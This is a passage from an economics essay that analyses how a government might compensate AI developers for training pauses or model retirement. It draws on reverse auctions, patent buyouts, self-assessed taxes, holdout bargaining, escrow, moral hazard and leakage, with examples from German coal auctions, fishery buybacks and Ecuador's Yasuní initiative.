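The discount disappears once investors expect compensation. If they know the government will make up any loss from the market price, a halt costs the owners nothing, and the shares trade at $200 billion as if no halt were possible. The government would then owe $120 billion. It can avoid this by fixing the valuation date before it first suggests paying anyone. The valuation should keep the discount for ordinary regulation that would come without payment, but exclude any effect of the buyout plan.

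Nobody can observe that discount directly, though. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had first asked, which might mean that investors weren't very worried about regulation, or that they were worried but wanted the shares anyway.

### What would a 12-month pause cost?

For a pause, the relevant figure is the difference the pause makes to the company's value, not the value of the whole company. The figures in the following example are invented but roughly in proportion to the real ones.

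If a developer stops all training for a year, it delays the profit it expects from all the models it hasn't yet released. If that profit is worth $330 billion today, a year's delay at a discount rate of 10% reduces its value to $300 billion, so the delay costs the developer $30 billion.

The developer has also booked $50 billion of computing power for the year to train and run its new models. As in Anthropic's September figures, 80% is non-cancellable, so the developer still has to pay $40 billion even if the chips sit idle. Adding that full amount to lost revenue would count some money twice, because part of that revenue would have gone to pay for the computing power.

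To offset this, the developer can use the booked chips to sell more of its old models. How much it earns depends mostly on its competitors. If they carry on, a developer that paused for a year would spend most of it selling models worse than those customers could download for free, because free models are only about four months behind the leaders. In that case, I assume extra sales of $15 billion. If every competitor pauses too, customers have nothing better to switch to, and extra sales could be $50 billion or, if demand is strong, $75 billion. Sales of $75 billion would be $1.88 per dollar of computing power, close to Anthropic's $1.82 in the first half of 2026.

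A pause can also affect the developer's lead over its competitors. If it pauses alone, I assume that it permanently loses a third of the later profit, or $100 billion. If everyone pauses, its lead doesn't change.

| Gain or loss, in billions of dollars | Pauses alone | All pause, weak demand | All pause, strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from new models arrives a year late | −30 | −30 | −30 |
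| Bills for chips it can't cancel | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Extra sales of old models | +15 | +50 | +75 |
| Lead over rivals | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −155 | −20 | +5 |

The same pause costs $155 billion in one case and roughly nothing in another. Most of the difference comes from the lead, which is the least certain number in the table. Without the lead, the pause in the first case would still cost $55 billion because the old models sell badly.

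Contracts could change the second row a lot. Anthropic will pay Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 under their latest agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion over a 12-month pause. If the 90-day notice period in the earlier draft still applies, Anthropic could cut this to about $9 billion. It has no such exit for Google's or Amazon's chips. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that these commitments create a strong incentive against any pause, and that Anthropic should disclose whether its contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty. Whether they would might be the most useful fact for a government planning to pay for pauses to know in advance. Getting a pause clause into the next round of contracts could be cheaper than paying for idle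 chips later.

A general pause might also make the company a less risky investment. Suppose the $330 billion already allows for a 20% chance that an accident, or the crackdown after one, wipes out everything the developer would have earned from new models. If a year of safety work by the whole industry halves that chance, the value of the later profit rises from $300 billion to $337.5 billion. Even the weak-demand case then shows a gain of $17.5 billion. A developer that pauses alone would get much less of this benefit, since an accident at a competitor could still lead to a crackdown.

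The example suggests a smaller loss from a general pause than Anthropic's share price would. If the whole $1.63 trillion depends on models that don't exist yet, delaying them by a year costs about $148 billion at a 10% discount rate and $213 billion at 15%. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October, so extra sales of old models would be very unlikely to cover the loss. Shareholders who believe in the price could reasonably say that they would lose a great deal even if everyone paused, while someone who thinks the price is a bubble would put the loss far lower.

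Anthropic's position fits the general pattern. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It has since delayed one training run on its own, but for about six weeks rather than a year.

This suggests that a payer should make its offer to each developer conditional on the others joining. Three developers like the one in the table would want $465 billion in total if each expected the others to continue. If each were sure the others would stop, they would want $60 billion with weak demand and perhaps nothing with strong demand. They would still need monitoring, because each would do best if its competitors paused and it didn't.

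## Setting a price by auction and paying over time

A developer knows far better than any government what a pause would cost it, and it has good reason to exaggerate. Appraisers can't do much to correct this, because they rely on assumptions that nobody can check. A payer can instead arrange the deal so that a developer loses money if it names the wrong price. Most known ways of doing this suit assets with more sellers, more buyers and fewer secrets than frontier AI.

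### Sellers who compete to be paid

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by offering to accept less. Suppose a government wants two of three data centres to stop training, and their owners would need at least $2 billion, $5 billion and $9 billion to agree. If the government pays each winner the lowest losing bid, $9 billion, each owner does best by bidding the amount it needs. Bidding more can't raise the price an owner receives but can lose it the deal, and an owner that bids less may win at a price below what it needs.

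Paying each winner its own bid would cost $7 billion instead of $18 billion if the bids stayed the same, but the owner who needs $2 billion will guess what the others are bidding and ask for perhaps $8 billion.

Germany used the pay-your-bid version to close coal-fired power stations. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes Germany as the only country to have held such an auction. Owners submitted sealed bids per megawatt (MW) of capacity. In the first round, in 2020, the government wanted 4,000 MW and bought 4,788 MW, because the rules let it accept in full the bid that crossed the target. The ceiling price was €165,000 per MW. Winning bids ranged from €6,047 to €150,000 per MW and averaged €66,259, for a total of about €317 million, according to the German energy regulator's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity*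 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020).

Reviewers disagree about whether Germany overpaid. Ember calculated in *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020) that the seven largest winning plants had together lost over €200 million in two years and had run at 12% of capacity in 2020. Ember left out income from heat and from electricity sold in advance, so the true losses may have been smaller. Srivastav and Zaehringer worry that giving winners only a month between the award and closure suited owners who already planned to close.

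On the other side, Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) summarises research finding that five rounds closed 10,000 MW for about €70,000 per MW, less than individual negotiations would have cost. Ember's case also weakened when electricity prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, because a plant that lost money in 2020 might have earned a lot in 2022. Current losses are therefore a poor guide to what an owner gives up by closing a plant, which also matters for AI companies that report large losses.

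The choice of unit caused more trouble. The regulator divided each bid by the plant's past carbon dioxide emissions per MW and accepted the bids with the lowest results. For example, a modern plant that had emitted 4,000 tonnes a year per MW might ask for €140,000 per MW, while an old one that had emitted 1,500 tonnes might ask for €60,000. The modern plant would win, at €35 per tonne of annual emissions against €40 for the old one, despite asking for more than twice as much per MW. Modern plants had higher emissions per MW because they ran for more hours, although they polluted less for each unit of electricity. By Ember's count, half the winning capacity was less than six years old. *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down*, from Frontier Economics, the consultancy where Zaehringer works, called this outcome predictable.

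If a government paid AI developers for each chip they stopped using, they would probably offer their oldest chips first. Paying by computing power would be better, but the government would still pay the same for a chip used to train frontier models as for an equally powerful one used for customer service.

The second coal phase-out auction was also oversubscribed, and winning bids for its 1,500 MW ranged from €0 to €59,000, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). In the third, owners offered less capacity than the government wanted, so every bid won, including some at €155,000. The average rose to €102,799, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* reports that three of the four rounds up to early 2023 were undersubscribed.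 If owners expect too few bids, they don't need to undercut each other and can all ask for the maximum price.

Germany threatened to close the plants of owners who held back, without compensation. The final round sought 542 MW but attracted bids for only about 280 MW, so the government banned the remaining 262 MW from burning coal and paid the owners nothing, starting with the oldest plants, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). The ceiling price also fell over the years. Agora Energiewende's *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* lists forced closure among the policy's "sticks". The US government could make a similar threat, since it could probably order a training pause without owing compensation. A developer that expects to be ordered to pause next year without compensation is more likely to accept a modest offer now.

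Frontier Economics would also have let owners name different prices for different closing dates. This could work well for pauses. A developer might ask for $2 billion to stop for three months and $20 billion for twelve, and the government could use those bids to estimate when delay becomes much more costly for the developer.

The main obstacle to using an auction for AI is that there are few sellers. Each coal plant that closes does some good, so a government can leave the plants that are most expensive to close running for a few more years. But a government that wants every frontier developer to pause has to accept every bid, so no developer loses by asking too much. Srivastav and Zaehringer conclude that auctions won't work where a few companies own most of the plants. Alberta, with three major private owners, negotiated instead and set aside just over 1 billion Canadian dollars. If the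 government doesn't need every chip, a reverse auction would suit a chip buyback much better, because chips have many owners.

### Letting other companies bid

When an asset has one owner but several possible buyers, the buyers' bids can help to reveal its value. In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) proposed using this method for drug patents. The government wants to buy a patent and release it so that anyone can make the drug cheaply, but it doesn't know what the patent is worth. It asks other companies for sealed bids, estimates the value from them, adds a mark-up and offers the owner that price, which the owner may refuse. If the owner accepts, the government usually releases the patent, but in a few randomly chosen cases it sells the patent to the highest bidder. These sales give companies a reason to bid seriously, because they may have to buy the patent.

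Suppose four companies bid $110 million, $100 million, $80 million and $50 million for a patent. Kremer suggests starting from the third-highest bid, so that one extreme bid can't move the price. If the highest bid has typically been 1.25 times the third-highest, the patent's estimated value is 1.25 × $80 million = $100 million. With a mark-up of two, the government offers the owner $200 million. If it releases nine patents in ten and sells the tenth to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, $100 million, its average cost is 0.9 × $200 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $190 million. Companies have no reason to bid less than the patent is worth to them, because a company's own bid decides only whether it wins.

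The mark-up partly reflects Kremer's estimate that inventions are worth at least twice as much to society as to their owners. It also helps when the owner knows more than the bidders. Suppose a developer knows what its model is worth, while bidders know only that the value lies between $20 billion and $100 billion, with every figure equally likely. Without a mark-up, a developer offered $60 billion sells only if the model is worth less than that, so the buyer gets something worth $40 billion on average. Bidders who realise this bid less, the developer sells in fewer cases, and the bids sink further. In Kremer's model they settle where

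B = ½ × (L + the smaller of U and M × B)

where B is the bid, L and U are the lowest and highest possible values, and M is the mark-up. With no mark-up (M = 1), bids fall to $20 billion and the developer practically never sells. At M = 1.5 they are $40 billion, the government offers $60 billion, and the developer sells half the time. At M = 2 they are $60 billion, the offer is $120 billion, and the developer always sells.

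The government then pays $120 billion for something worth $60 billion on average. With a drug, the public gets cheaper medicine in return, and the mark-up encourages more inventions. A mark-up on dangerous capabilities would encourage developers to build more of them, which nobody wants, so the only good reason to pay so much would be that the danger is very large.

The occasional real sales are an even bigger problem. The government would delete a dangerous model's weights instead of releasing them, but it would still have to sell some models to the winning bidders to keep bidders honest. If it bought models from three developers, each with a 10% chance of a real sale, the chance of at least one going to a new owner would be 27%. A 1% chance would be safer but would give bidders little reason to take the auction seriously. If inspecting a model properly costs $50 million and the winner expects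 to gain $2 billion, a 1% chance of that gain is worth only $20 million. The government could sell the winner a version with the dangerous abilities blocked, but then the bids would reflect the value of that version instead of the original.

Inspection is also risky because a bidder has to read a training method to value it, and may then no longer need to buy it. This is less of a problem for a drug patent, because the patent is already public and trials provide good evidence of whether the drug works. The companies best able to judge what is for sale are the developer's rivals. The government could let them query the model in a secure building without seeing the weights, which would help them value the model but not the know-how.

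Few companies could bid. Kremer gives the example of a generic asthma drug with fourteen manufacturers, and he says the auction isn't appropriate for thin markets. Perhaps half a dozen companies could run and sell a frontier model, and the government might be trying to stop several of them. The owner could also bribe bidders to bid high. With the figures above, each extra $1 million on the third-highest bid brings the owner $2.5 million, and the bidders rarely have to pay. One of Kremer's defences is to make a suspected cheat buy the patent at its inflated bid, but in this case the government would be handing a dangerous capability to a company it suspected of cheating.

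In thin markets, Kremer would base the payment on sales after the buyout, but a retired capability has no sales. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* also uses market results to set the payment, and it accounts for sellers inflating their sales. A developer could easily inflate its sales by cutting subscription prices for a few months.

### Owners who name their own price

In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger suggested that owners should declare the taxable value of their own property, on condition that anyone could buy it at that price. Declaring a higher value reduces the risk of being forced to sell for too little but increases the tax. An AI version would require each developer to declare a price for retiring a particular model, pay a yearly tax on that price, and retire the model if the government chose to pay it.

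Under this tax, owners have reason to declare their true price only if the tax rate matches the chance of a sale. Suppose the tax is 5% a year and a developer would need $100 billion to sell. Adding $1 billion to the declared price costs the developer $50 million a year and brings in another $1 billion if the government buys. The developer therefore gains by overstating its price if it thinks the chance of a purchase that year is above 5%, and by understating it if the chance is lower. But if a government seriously plans to buy, that chance moves towards 100%, and a tax that high is hardly practical.

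A developer can also avoid a sale by declaring a value higher than the government can pay. If everyone knows that the government can't spend more than $150 billion, the developer can declare a value of $160 billion. It then pays $8 billion a year in tax instead of $5 billion and never has to sell.

The problem is worse when the owner knows far more than the state. A developer whose next model is nearly ready might declare a high price for the old one and hope that the state buys it just before it becomes obsolete. If a model has a dangerous ability that outsiders haven't noticed, the developer can avoid the tax by not disclosing it. With ordinary property, other buyers would buy anything priced too low, but here the state would be the only permitted buyer, and it wouldn't be able to tell that the price was too low.

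Self-assessment may work better as insurance. Each developer would declare what a pause would cost it, pay 5% of that sum every year, and receive the full sum if the government ordered a pause. Suppose a developer has seen its new model misbehave in tests and thinks an order is 40% likely. Each extra $1 billion of cover costs it $50 million and is worth $400 million on average, so it will declare a very large loss. The insurer would lose money, but the government could at least treat a sudden jump in the declared figure as a warning that something was wrong.

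### The last developer to sign

Even a government that knew each developer's true loss could pay far more than that loss. If a pause is useless unless everyone joins, each developer can ask for a share of what the whole pause is worth. A developer that delays agreement to get such a share is called a holdout.

Suppose a pause is worth $200 billion to a government if developers A, B and C all join, and nothing otherwise. Each developer would lose $20 billion by pausing, so the real cost is $60 billion. The government negotiates with them one at a time and pays each when it signs. The pause starts when all three have signed. In each negotiation, the two sides split the remaining gain equally.

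When the government reaches C, it has already spent the money for A and B. C's signature is worth $200 billion to the government and costs C $20 billion, so they settle halfway, at $110 billion. The government can foresee this when it bargains with B, so B's signature is worth only $90 billion to it, and B gets $55 billion. A's signature is then worth $35 billion, and A gets $27.5 billion. The government pays $192.5 billion in total, more than three times what the developers lose.

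If the pause were worth $100 billion, C would get $60 billion and B $30 billion. That would leave $10 billion for A, which needs $20 billion. The government would never start, even though the pause is worth $40 billion more than it costs. Every developer would also want to sign last, which would delay the pause further.

Kremer found a similar problem with patents that are worth little on their own. If two patents are worth $10 million each separately and $100 million together, whichever one the government buys last adds $90 million. Both owners can expect to be last, so the pair costs about $180 million before any mark-up. Kremer proposes that the government offer to buy the whole set and, if the owners can't agree, buy from only one of them, chosen at random. That works for patents because releasing one still does some good, whereas in this example a pause by one developer does none. He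 also warns that inventors might split an invention into several patents to collect more money, and a developer could similarly spin off a laboratory and demand a second payment.

An offer that binds only if all three developers accept would be much cheaper. The government offers each one $25 billion, or $75 billion in total, and sets a date by which all must accept. Each developer gains $5 billion if all accept and nothing if any refuses. None risks pausing alone, which cost almost eight times as much as pausing together in the earlier example of a 12-month pause.

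However, the government has to guess what each developer will accept. If each of the three developers independently has a 90% chance of accepting $25 billion, the chance that all three accept is only about 73%. A developer may also refuse in the hope that a government so worried about the danger will offer more. The deadline works only if the government would withdraw the offer, or could impose something worse on a developer that refused, such as an unpaid pause.

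Compulsory purchase at an appraised price removes the bargaining. If the appraisal is exactly right, the government pays $60 billion. If the appraisers put each loss at $35 billion, the government overpays by $45 billion in total. If they put it at $10 billion, each developer is underpaid by $10 billion and will probably sue.

A government also cannot compel foreign developers. Suppose A and B are American and C is Chinese. If the US government pays A and B $20 billion each before negotiating with C, C can still get $110 billion. If it negotiates with C first, C's agreement is worth only $160 billion to it, because it must still spend $40 billion on the others, and C gets $90 billion. The government would therefore save $20 billion by making its orders to A and B conditional on C's agreement, though C would still receive far more than A or B.

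### When to hand over the money

A developer that is paid up front can later resume training, while one that is paid over time has to trust the payer. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin for separating cotton fibre from seeds, faced the second problem after he sold South Carolina his patent rights there for $50,000 in 1802. Kremer recounts that the state stopped paying in 1803, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, before its legislature relented in 1804. Whitney had nothing to withhold from the state because local carpenters could easily copy the machine.

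Suppose a developer agrees to a two-year pause for $24 billion, and after 18 months it could gain $10 billion by resuming early.

| Payment terms | Paid after 18 months | What the developer loses by resuming then |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum at the start | $24 billion | Nothing, unless the payer sues |
| $1 billion a month | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| $0.5 billion a month and $12 billion at the end | $9 billion | $15 billion |
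| Lump sum with full clawback | $24 billion | $24 billion, if the payer can collect it |

With equal instalments, the developer has less reason to comply as the end approaches, because less money remains to be paid. A large final payment corrects this, but the developer then has more to lose if the payer defaults. With escrow, a third party such as a bank holds the money and releases it once inspectors confirm that the developer has complied, so neither side has to trust the other as much. A clawback clause, which requires the developer to repay money after a breach, is useful only if the developer still has the money and a court can make it pay.

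The temptation could be much greater than $10 billion. In the earlier 12-month example, a general pause cost a developer $20 billion when demand was weak, but falling behind rivals cost $100 billion. A developer that secretly resumed while the others stayed paused might gain a lead of similar value. Withholding its whole compensation would not be enough to stop it, so the payer could also ask the developer to put some of its own money in escrow. Anthropic could probably afford this out of its cash reserves, but a smaller company might not be able to.

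If a developer gives up a capability permanently, payments should continue for as long as the developer could profitably rebuild it. That period may last only until anyone can download an equivalent.

Payers can change their minds too. During the energy crisis that followed the invasion of Ukraine, Germany temporarily let 12 of the coal units it had paid to close return to the market. They made up about 40% of the capacity it had bought, according to Frontier Economics. A government that had bought a dangerous model and kept the weights might want to use it in a war, so a scheme meant to retire the model should require the developer to delete them.

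### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would forgo. The money would go in instalments over 13 years into a trust fund administered by the United Nations, which would invest it in renewable energy and other projects. Donors of at least $50,000 would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador ever drilled, according to *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), published under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity.

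But by August 2013, donors had promised the fund $52.2 million and deposited only $10.2 million, less than 0.3% of the target. Italy had paid 9% of the $44.1 million it promised. Americas Quarterly reports $13 million in donations and $116 million in pledges, perhaps because its totals include money outside the fund. Correa dissolved the scheme that August and opened the area to drilling, as PBS (2013) reported.

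Ecuador had reserved the right to end the scheme if it didn't have $100 million by the end of 2011. This gave early donors little reassurance, since $100 million was under 3% of the $3.6 billion total. Pledges that became binding only when they added up to the full amount would have been safer for donors, and with a deadline, Ecuador would have known fairly soon whether it had a deal.

Correa also gave donors reasons to doubt him. Martin and Scholz write in *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative* that he pursued a "Plan B" of drilling while his officials were collecting money. In 2009 he signed an agreement that let Russian companies explore the neighbouring block, and in March 2010 he announced a licensing process for the Yasuní field itself. Germany withdrew its support later that year. Scholz points out that compensating countries for lost oil income could lead to enormous demands for money.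 Ramón Sánchez (2025) argues in *The Yasuní-ITT Initiative* that fear of setting a precedent contributed to the initiative's failure. A government that pays one AI developer to stop should expect others to ask for the same.

Even full funding might not have kept the oil in the ground. The United Nations Development Programme later estimated the potential oil revenue at more than $10 billion. Because the certificates paid no interest, Ecuador could have drilled, refunded all $3.6 billion and kept over $6 billion before costs. The repayment required by a clawback clause needs to rise with the value of what the seller might take back.

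A developer that keeps its staff and chips could reverse course much as Ecuador did. It would have a harder time ignoring a contract, because courts have more power over a company than over a sovereign state. However, a training run is much harder to detect than an oil rig. Ecuador's oil also didn't become obsolete in the six years the country waited for $10 million, whereas a frontier developer's lead might last a few months, so the full payment should probably be in escrow before anyone asks the developer to stop.

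## How the promise of payment changes what developers do

Payment terms can hold developers to a deal they have signed. But developers will start changing their behavior as soon as they think a deal is likely, perhaps years before they sign, and will keep adjusting after it ends. Some of these changes could leave a payer worse off than if it had offered nothing.

### Building a model in order to sell it

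Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build and would earn only $6 billion from customers. Normally nobody would build it. Now suppose that a government might pay $15 billion to retire it. If the chance of a buyout is p, the developer can expect

15p + 6(1 − p)

billion dollars. That is more than $10 billion once p exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Above that point, the prospect of payment brings a dangerous model into existence, which is moral hazard in its plainest form.

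The developer can also raise p, the chance of a buyout. Suppose it spends another $0.5 billion making the model better at hacking, and this raises p from 40% to 60%. Its expected income rises from $9.6 billion to $11.4 billion, which turns an expected loss of $0.4 billion into an expected profit of $0.9 billion.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, analysed a similar problem for land that the government might take. They found that when an owner's use of the land doesn't affect the government's decision, full compensation is inefficient and paying nothing is efficient. For example, a developer might have a choice between spending $6.4 billion on a system worth $16 billion and spending $10 billion on one worth $20 billion, with a 20% chance that the government will shut the system down. The extra $3.6 billion adds $4 billion of value, but only if there is no shutdown,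 so on average it adds $3.2 billion and isn't worth spending. A developer that expects full compensation gets the $4 billion either way, so it spends the extra money.

Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, derive the general rule. An owner keeps investing until

(1 − p)V′ + pC′ = 1

where V′ is the value that one more dollar of investment adds to the property, and C′ is the amount it adds to the compensation. The best outcome for society requires (1 − p)V′ = 1, so C′ has to be zero. The payment can be large, as long as it doesn't grow when the owner invests more.

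The problem is worse for AI than for land because further investment in a dangerous AI system may make the government more likely to intervene. In Miceli and Segerson's model, by contrast, a well-meaning government takes land only if the public project is worth more than what stands there, so an owner who expects too little compensation may overbuild to prevent the taking.

Still, the leading developers would be unlikely to build models mainly to sell them to a government. Investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and $15 billion is small by comparison. A company with good engineers and few customers would be more tempted.

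### Plants that made more waste to destroy it

Chemical plants have responded to a similar incentive. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas formed as waste in making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto climate treaty, plants in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying the gas and sell them to richer countries. Each tonne destroyed earned thousands of credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. In round numbers, 10,000 credits at $10 each would pay a plant $100,000 for burning one tonne.

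Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. Their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

Russia had a related scheme, supervised by the national government. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that every such project in Russia raised its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits from the extra waste. At at least two plants, waste rose without a matching rise in the main product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so higher demand for the product can't explain the increase. Four Russian plants issued an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits.

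Like these plants, an AI developer knows more than the payer about its own operations and decides how much of the unwanted thing to make. But the plants could make extra waste very cheaply, whereas a frontier model costs billions, so only a very large payment would make it worth building one to sell. Mistakes would also be more dangerous with AI. The plants burned the extra gas, and most of the harm came from false credits that let other companies pollute. A dangerous model could escape its developer's control, or a thief could copy it, before anyone bought it.

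As a remedy, Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark. Regulators would assume a low standard rate of waste per tonne of refrigerant, and plants would earn nothing for waste above that rate.

### Cut-off dates and caps

A government could apply the same idea to AI by paying only for models that existed on a certain date, but frontier models become outdated within months. In April 2026, Krueger proposed buying out the chip industry, so developers could have started planning around the idea by that summer. But a model finished before April would hardly be worth buying in 2027.

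It would be better to apply the date to the company. The government could calculate each developer's payment from the compute it held on some past date, and in return the developer would give up whatever models it had when the scheme began. A more alarming model would then not increase the payment. The developer might still try to frighten the government into making the offer sooner, but it would have little to gain if the fixed sum were close to what it would lose by giving up its models.

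A simpler rule is to cap the payment at what the developer has spent. In the first example, the developer would receive at most $10 billion for a model that cost $10 billion, so it could never profit by building one that customers didn't want.

The cap doesn't prevent overspending on models that customers do want, though. Suppose the developer choosing between the $6.4 billion and $10 billion systems gets its money back after a shutdown. It expects a profit of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 − 10 = $8 billion from the expensive system and 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 6.4 − 6.4 = $7.68 billion from the cheap one, so it still builds the expensive one. If it instead received a fixed $6 billion after a shutdown, however much it had spent, it would expect $7.2 billion from the expensive system and $7.6 billion from the cheap one, and would build the cheap one. A cap therefore works best with a cut-off date, so that the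 payment covers only money spent before developers could expect the scheme. Auditors would still have to check whether developers had moved the costs of other models onto the one for sale.

Paying nothing has drawbacks too. Miceli and Segerson note that it can distort the timing of development. A developer that fears an unpaid ban might rush its model onto the market, hoping that systems already in use will be exempt. A government that doesn't have to pay may also impose too many halts, because it ignores what they cost developers.

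Miceli and Segerson propose a threshold rule under which the government compensates owners in full if its action costs more than it is worth, and pays nothing if the action is justified. Under this rule, an AI developer would get nothing if its model was dangerous enough to justify the halt, and full payment if it was not. This would give both the government and developers good incentives if courts could tell the two cases apart, but experts' estimates of the danger currently differ by a factor of thousands.

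Miceli (2007) argues in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that the compensation rule makes no difference to how much landowners invest. But in his model the landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land. That assumption might suit a small town whose residents vote for a new park, but it fits poorly with a scheme to pay AI developers, in which a handful of companies would collect money from millions of taxpayers.

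### The weakest sellers come first

When an offer is open, the owners with the least to lose accept it first. Economists call this adverse selection, and governments have often met it when paying fishing crews to give up their boats. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* reports that cutting the number of boats has usually had a modest effect on what a fleet can catch, because the oldest and least efficient boats go first. *Fisheries subsidies reform in China* finds that the country's retirement payments also removed mainly older and smaller vessels.

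Suppose a government offers $10 billion to any AI developer that pauses for a year, and three developers would lose $2 billion, $8 billion and $30 billion by pausing. The first two accept, and the government pays them $20 billion in total. The third, which is probably the leader and so the most important one to pause, carries on and picks up some of their customers.

Adverse selection isn't inevitable. In the 1990s, the US government bought 79 New England boats that fished for cod, haddock and similar species. These boats held less than 5% of the permits but caught 19% of the fish, according to *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers, and 40 of them gave tighter fishing rules as a reason for selling, while 13 said the programme let them sell an old boat or get a price they couldn't get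 elsewhere.

A government can get better sellers if it also makes continuing less attractive. China cut harmful fishing subsidies while raising payments for retiring boats, and *Fisheries subsidies reform in China* found that both changes helped shrink the fleet. For AI, the equivalent might be a strict limit on research compute and an offer to pay developers who stop altogether.

### Paying for restraint that was coming anyway

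Some sellers would have stopped without the money. In Ukraine, companies earned carbon credits for preventing fires in coal waste, but Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that many such projects were already under way when their developers noticed the scheme. The researcher Vladyslav Zhezherin compared it to "printing money". Öko-Institut's *Climate impact of carbon credits is substantially overestimated* attributes the overestimation partly to rules that give sellers too much freedom to choose the assumptions behind their claims.

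AI developers halted work several times in 2026 without being paid, and they could make similar claims fairly easily. Only the developer knows what it planned, and it can always draw up a more ambitious schedule to show the payer.

The simplest protection is to pay nothing for the first few months of any pause. But a developer that expects a paid scheme soon may then put off a voluntary pause until the scheme begins. A government could avoid this by promising to count time spent in an unpaid pause since a set past date towards those first few months. Developers that had already paused would then be paid sooner than those that had waited.

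### Sellers who come back

The New England buyback cost $24.4 million, or about $309,000 for each of the 79 boats it bought. But the fishery also had hundreds of unused permits, and their owners could still use them. By 1998, 62 previously idle boats had started fishing. They caught only about 10% as much as the 79 boats had, but judging by their length, weight and engine power, they had over two-thirds of those boats' potential capacity.

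GAO also counted nine sellers who bought a boat with the buyback money and went back to the same fishery. Their catch brought the total loss to about 15% of what the government had bought. Almost half of the sellers interviewed were still active in the fishery, and only six had retired.

If a government buys out an AI developer, the shareholders will have money to invest and the engineers and researchers will need jobs, so they could start another company. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals. California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally won't enforce a contract that bars an employee from working for a competitor. It does allow such a promise from an owner who sells a business, so a buyout contract could bind the founders but probably not most of the staff.

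Sellers who keep part of their business can also get more out of what remains. Fishery managers call this "capital stuffing", for example when a crew fits a bigger engine to its one remaining boat. If a developer sells the use of 30% of its chips, and better methods double what each chip can do within a year, the remaining 70% will give it 140% of its former effective compute by the end of that year.

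The best counter-example comes from the Bering Sea off Alaska, where 30 factory trawlers caught and processed pollock. A 1998 law required the government to buy nine of them for $90.2 million, required eight to be scrapped, and barred new trawlers except as replacements. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative with a guaranteed amount of fish to divide among themselves. No owner could then gain by catching fish before the others did, so the cooperative withdrew four more boats on its own. GAO found that the lost capacity had not returned.

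This fishery resembles frontier AI in having a few large, expensive and well-known operations. A government could likewise ban new frontier developers and guarantee each existing one a share of the permitted compute. But the fishing operations were guaranteed a share of what they were competing for, whereas compute is only an input to AI development. Two developers with fixed shares of compute would still compete to make the first big discovery, so the race would slow but wouldn't end.

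### Activity that moves elsewhere

Even if no seller comes back, activity outside the scheme may expand. After Washington State bought back salmon permits, GAO found 229 of the sellers fishing in Oregon and Alaska. Their salmon catch in Oregon rose by more than 70% between 1994 and 1998, and their catch of other fish in Alaska more than tripled. Italy's buyback let other countries' fleets grow, according to *Buybacks in Fisheries*, while a buyback shared by several countries did better.

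The economics of this leakage is best developed for fossil fuels. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) considers a group of countries that want to cut emissions while the rest of the world doesn't. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and outsiders burn more. If it digs up less coal, the price rises and outsiders dig up more. Most estimates put the leakage at 5% to 25% of the group's cut, though one long-run estimate reaches 130%, which would mean the policy increases global emissions.

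Harstad's solution is to buy foreign coal deposits and leave them in the ground, starting with those that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal will sell for $70 a tonne once the group has acted, and each tonne does $20 of harm. The group should buy every foreign deposit that costs between $50 and $70 a tonne to mine. A deposit that costs $65 a tonne to mine would earn its owner only $5 a tonne, so it is cheap to buy. Afterwards, outsiders have no deposits left that a small price rise would make profitable, so the group can cut its own mining without causing them to mine more.

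This suggests that paying only the leading AI developers would be a mistake. The equivalent of a $65 deposit is a company that isn't quite competitive now but would expand if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped. Its owners might accept a modest sum. Without a deal with them, much of the money paid to the leaders could be wasted.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because a new AI company can appear wherever there are chips and skilled people, unlike a coal deposit. Harstad admits that even coal owners may search harder for new deposits if they can sell them to the group. He also suggests that renting deposits may be safer than buying them, since a foreign government could sell a deposit and later nationalise it. For AI, renting would mean paying foreign developers month by month. Advanced chips are probably more like coal than AI companies are, since only one user at a time can have a chip and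 few factories can make more.

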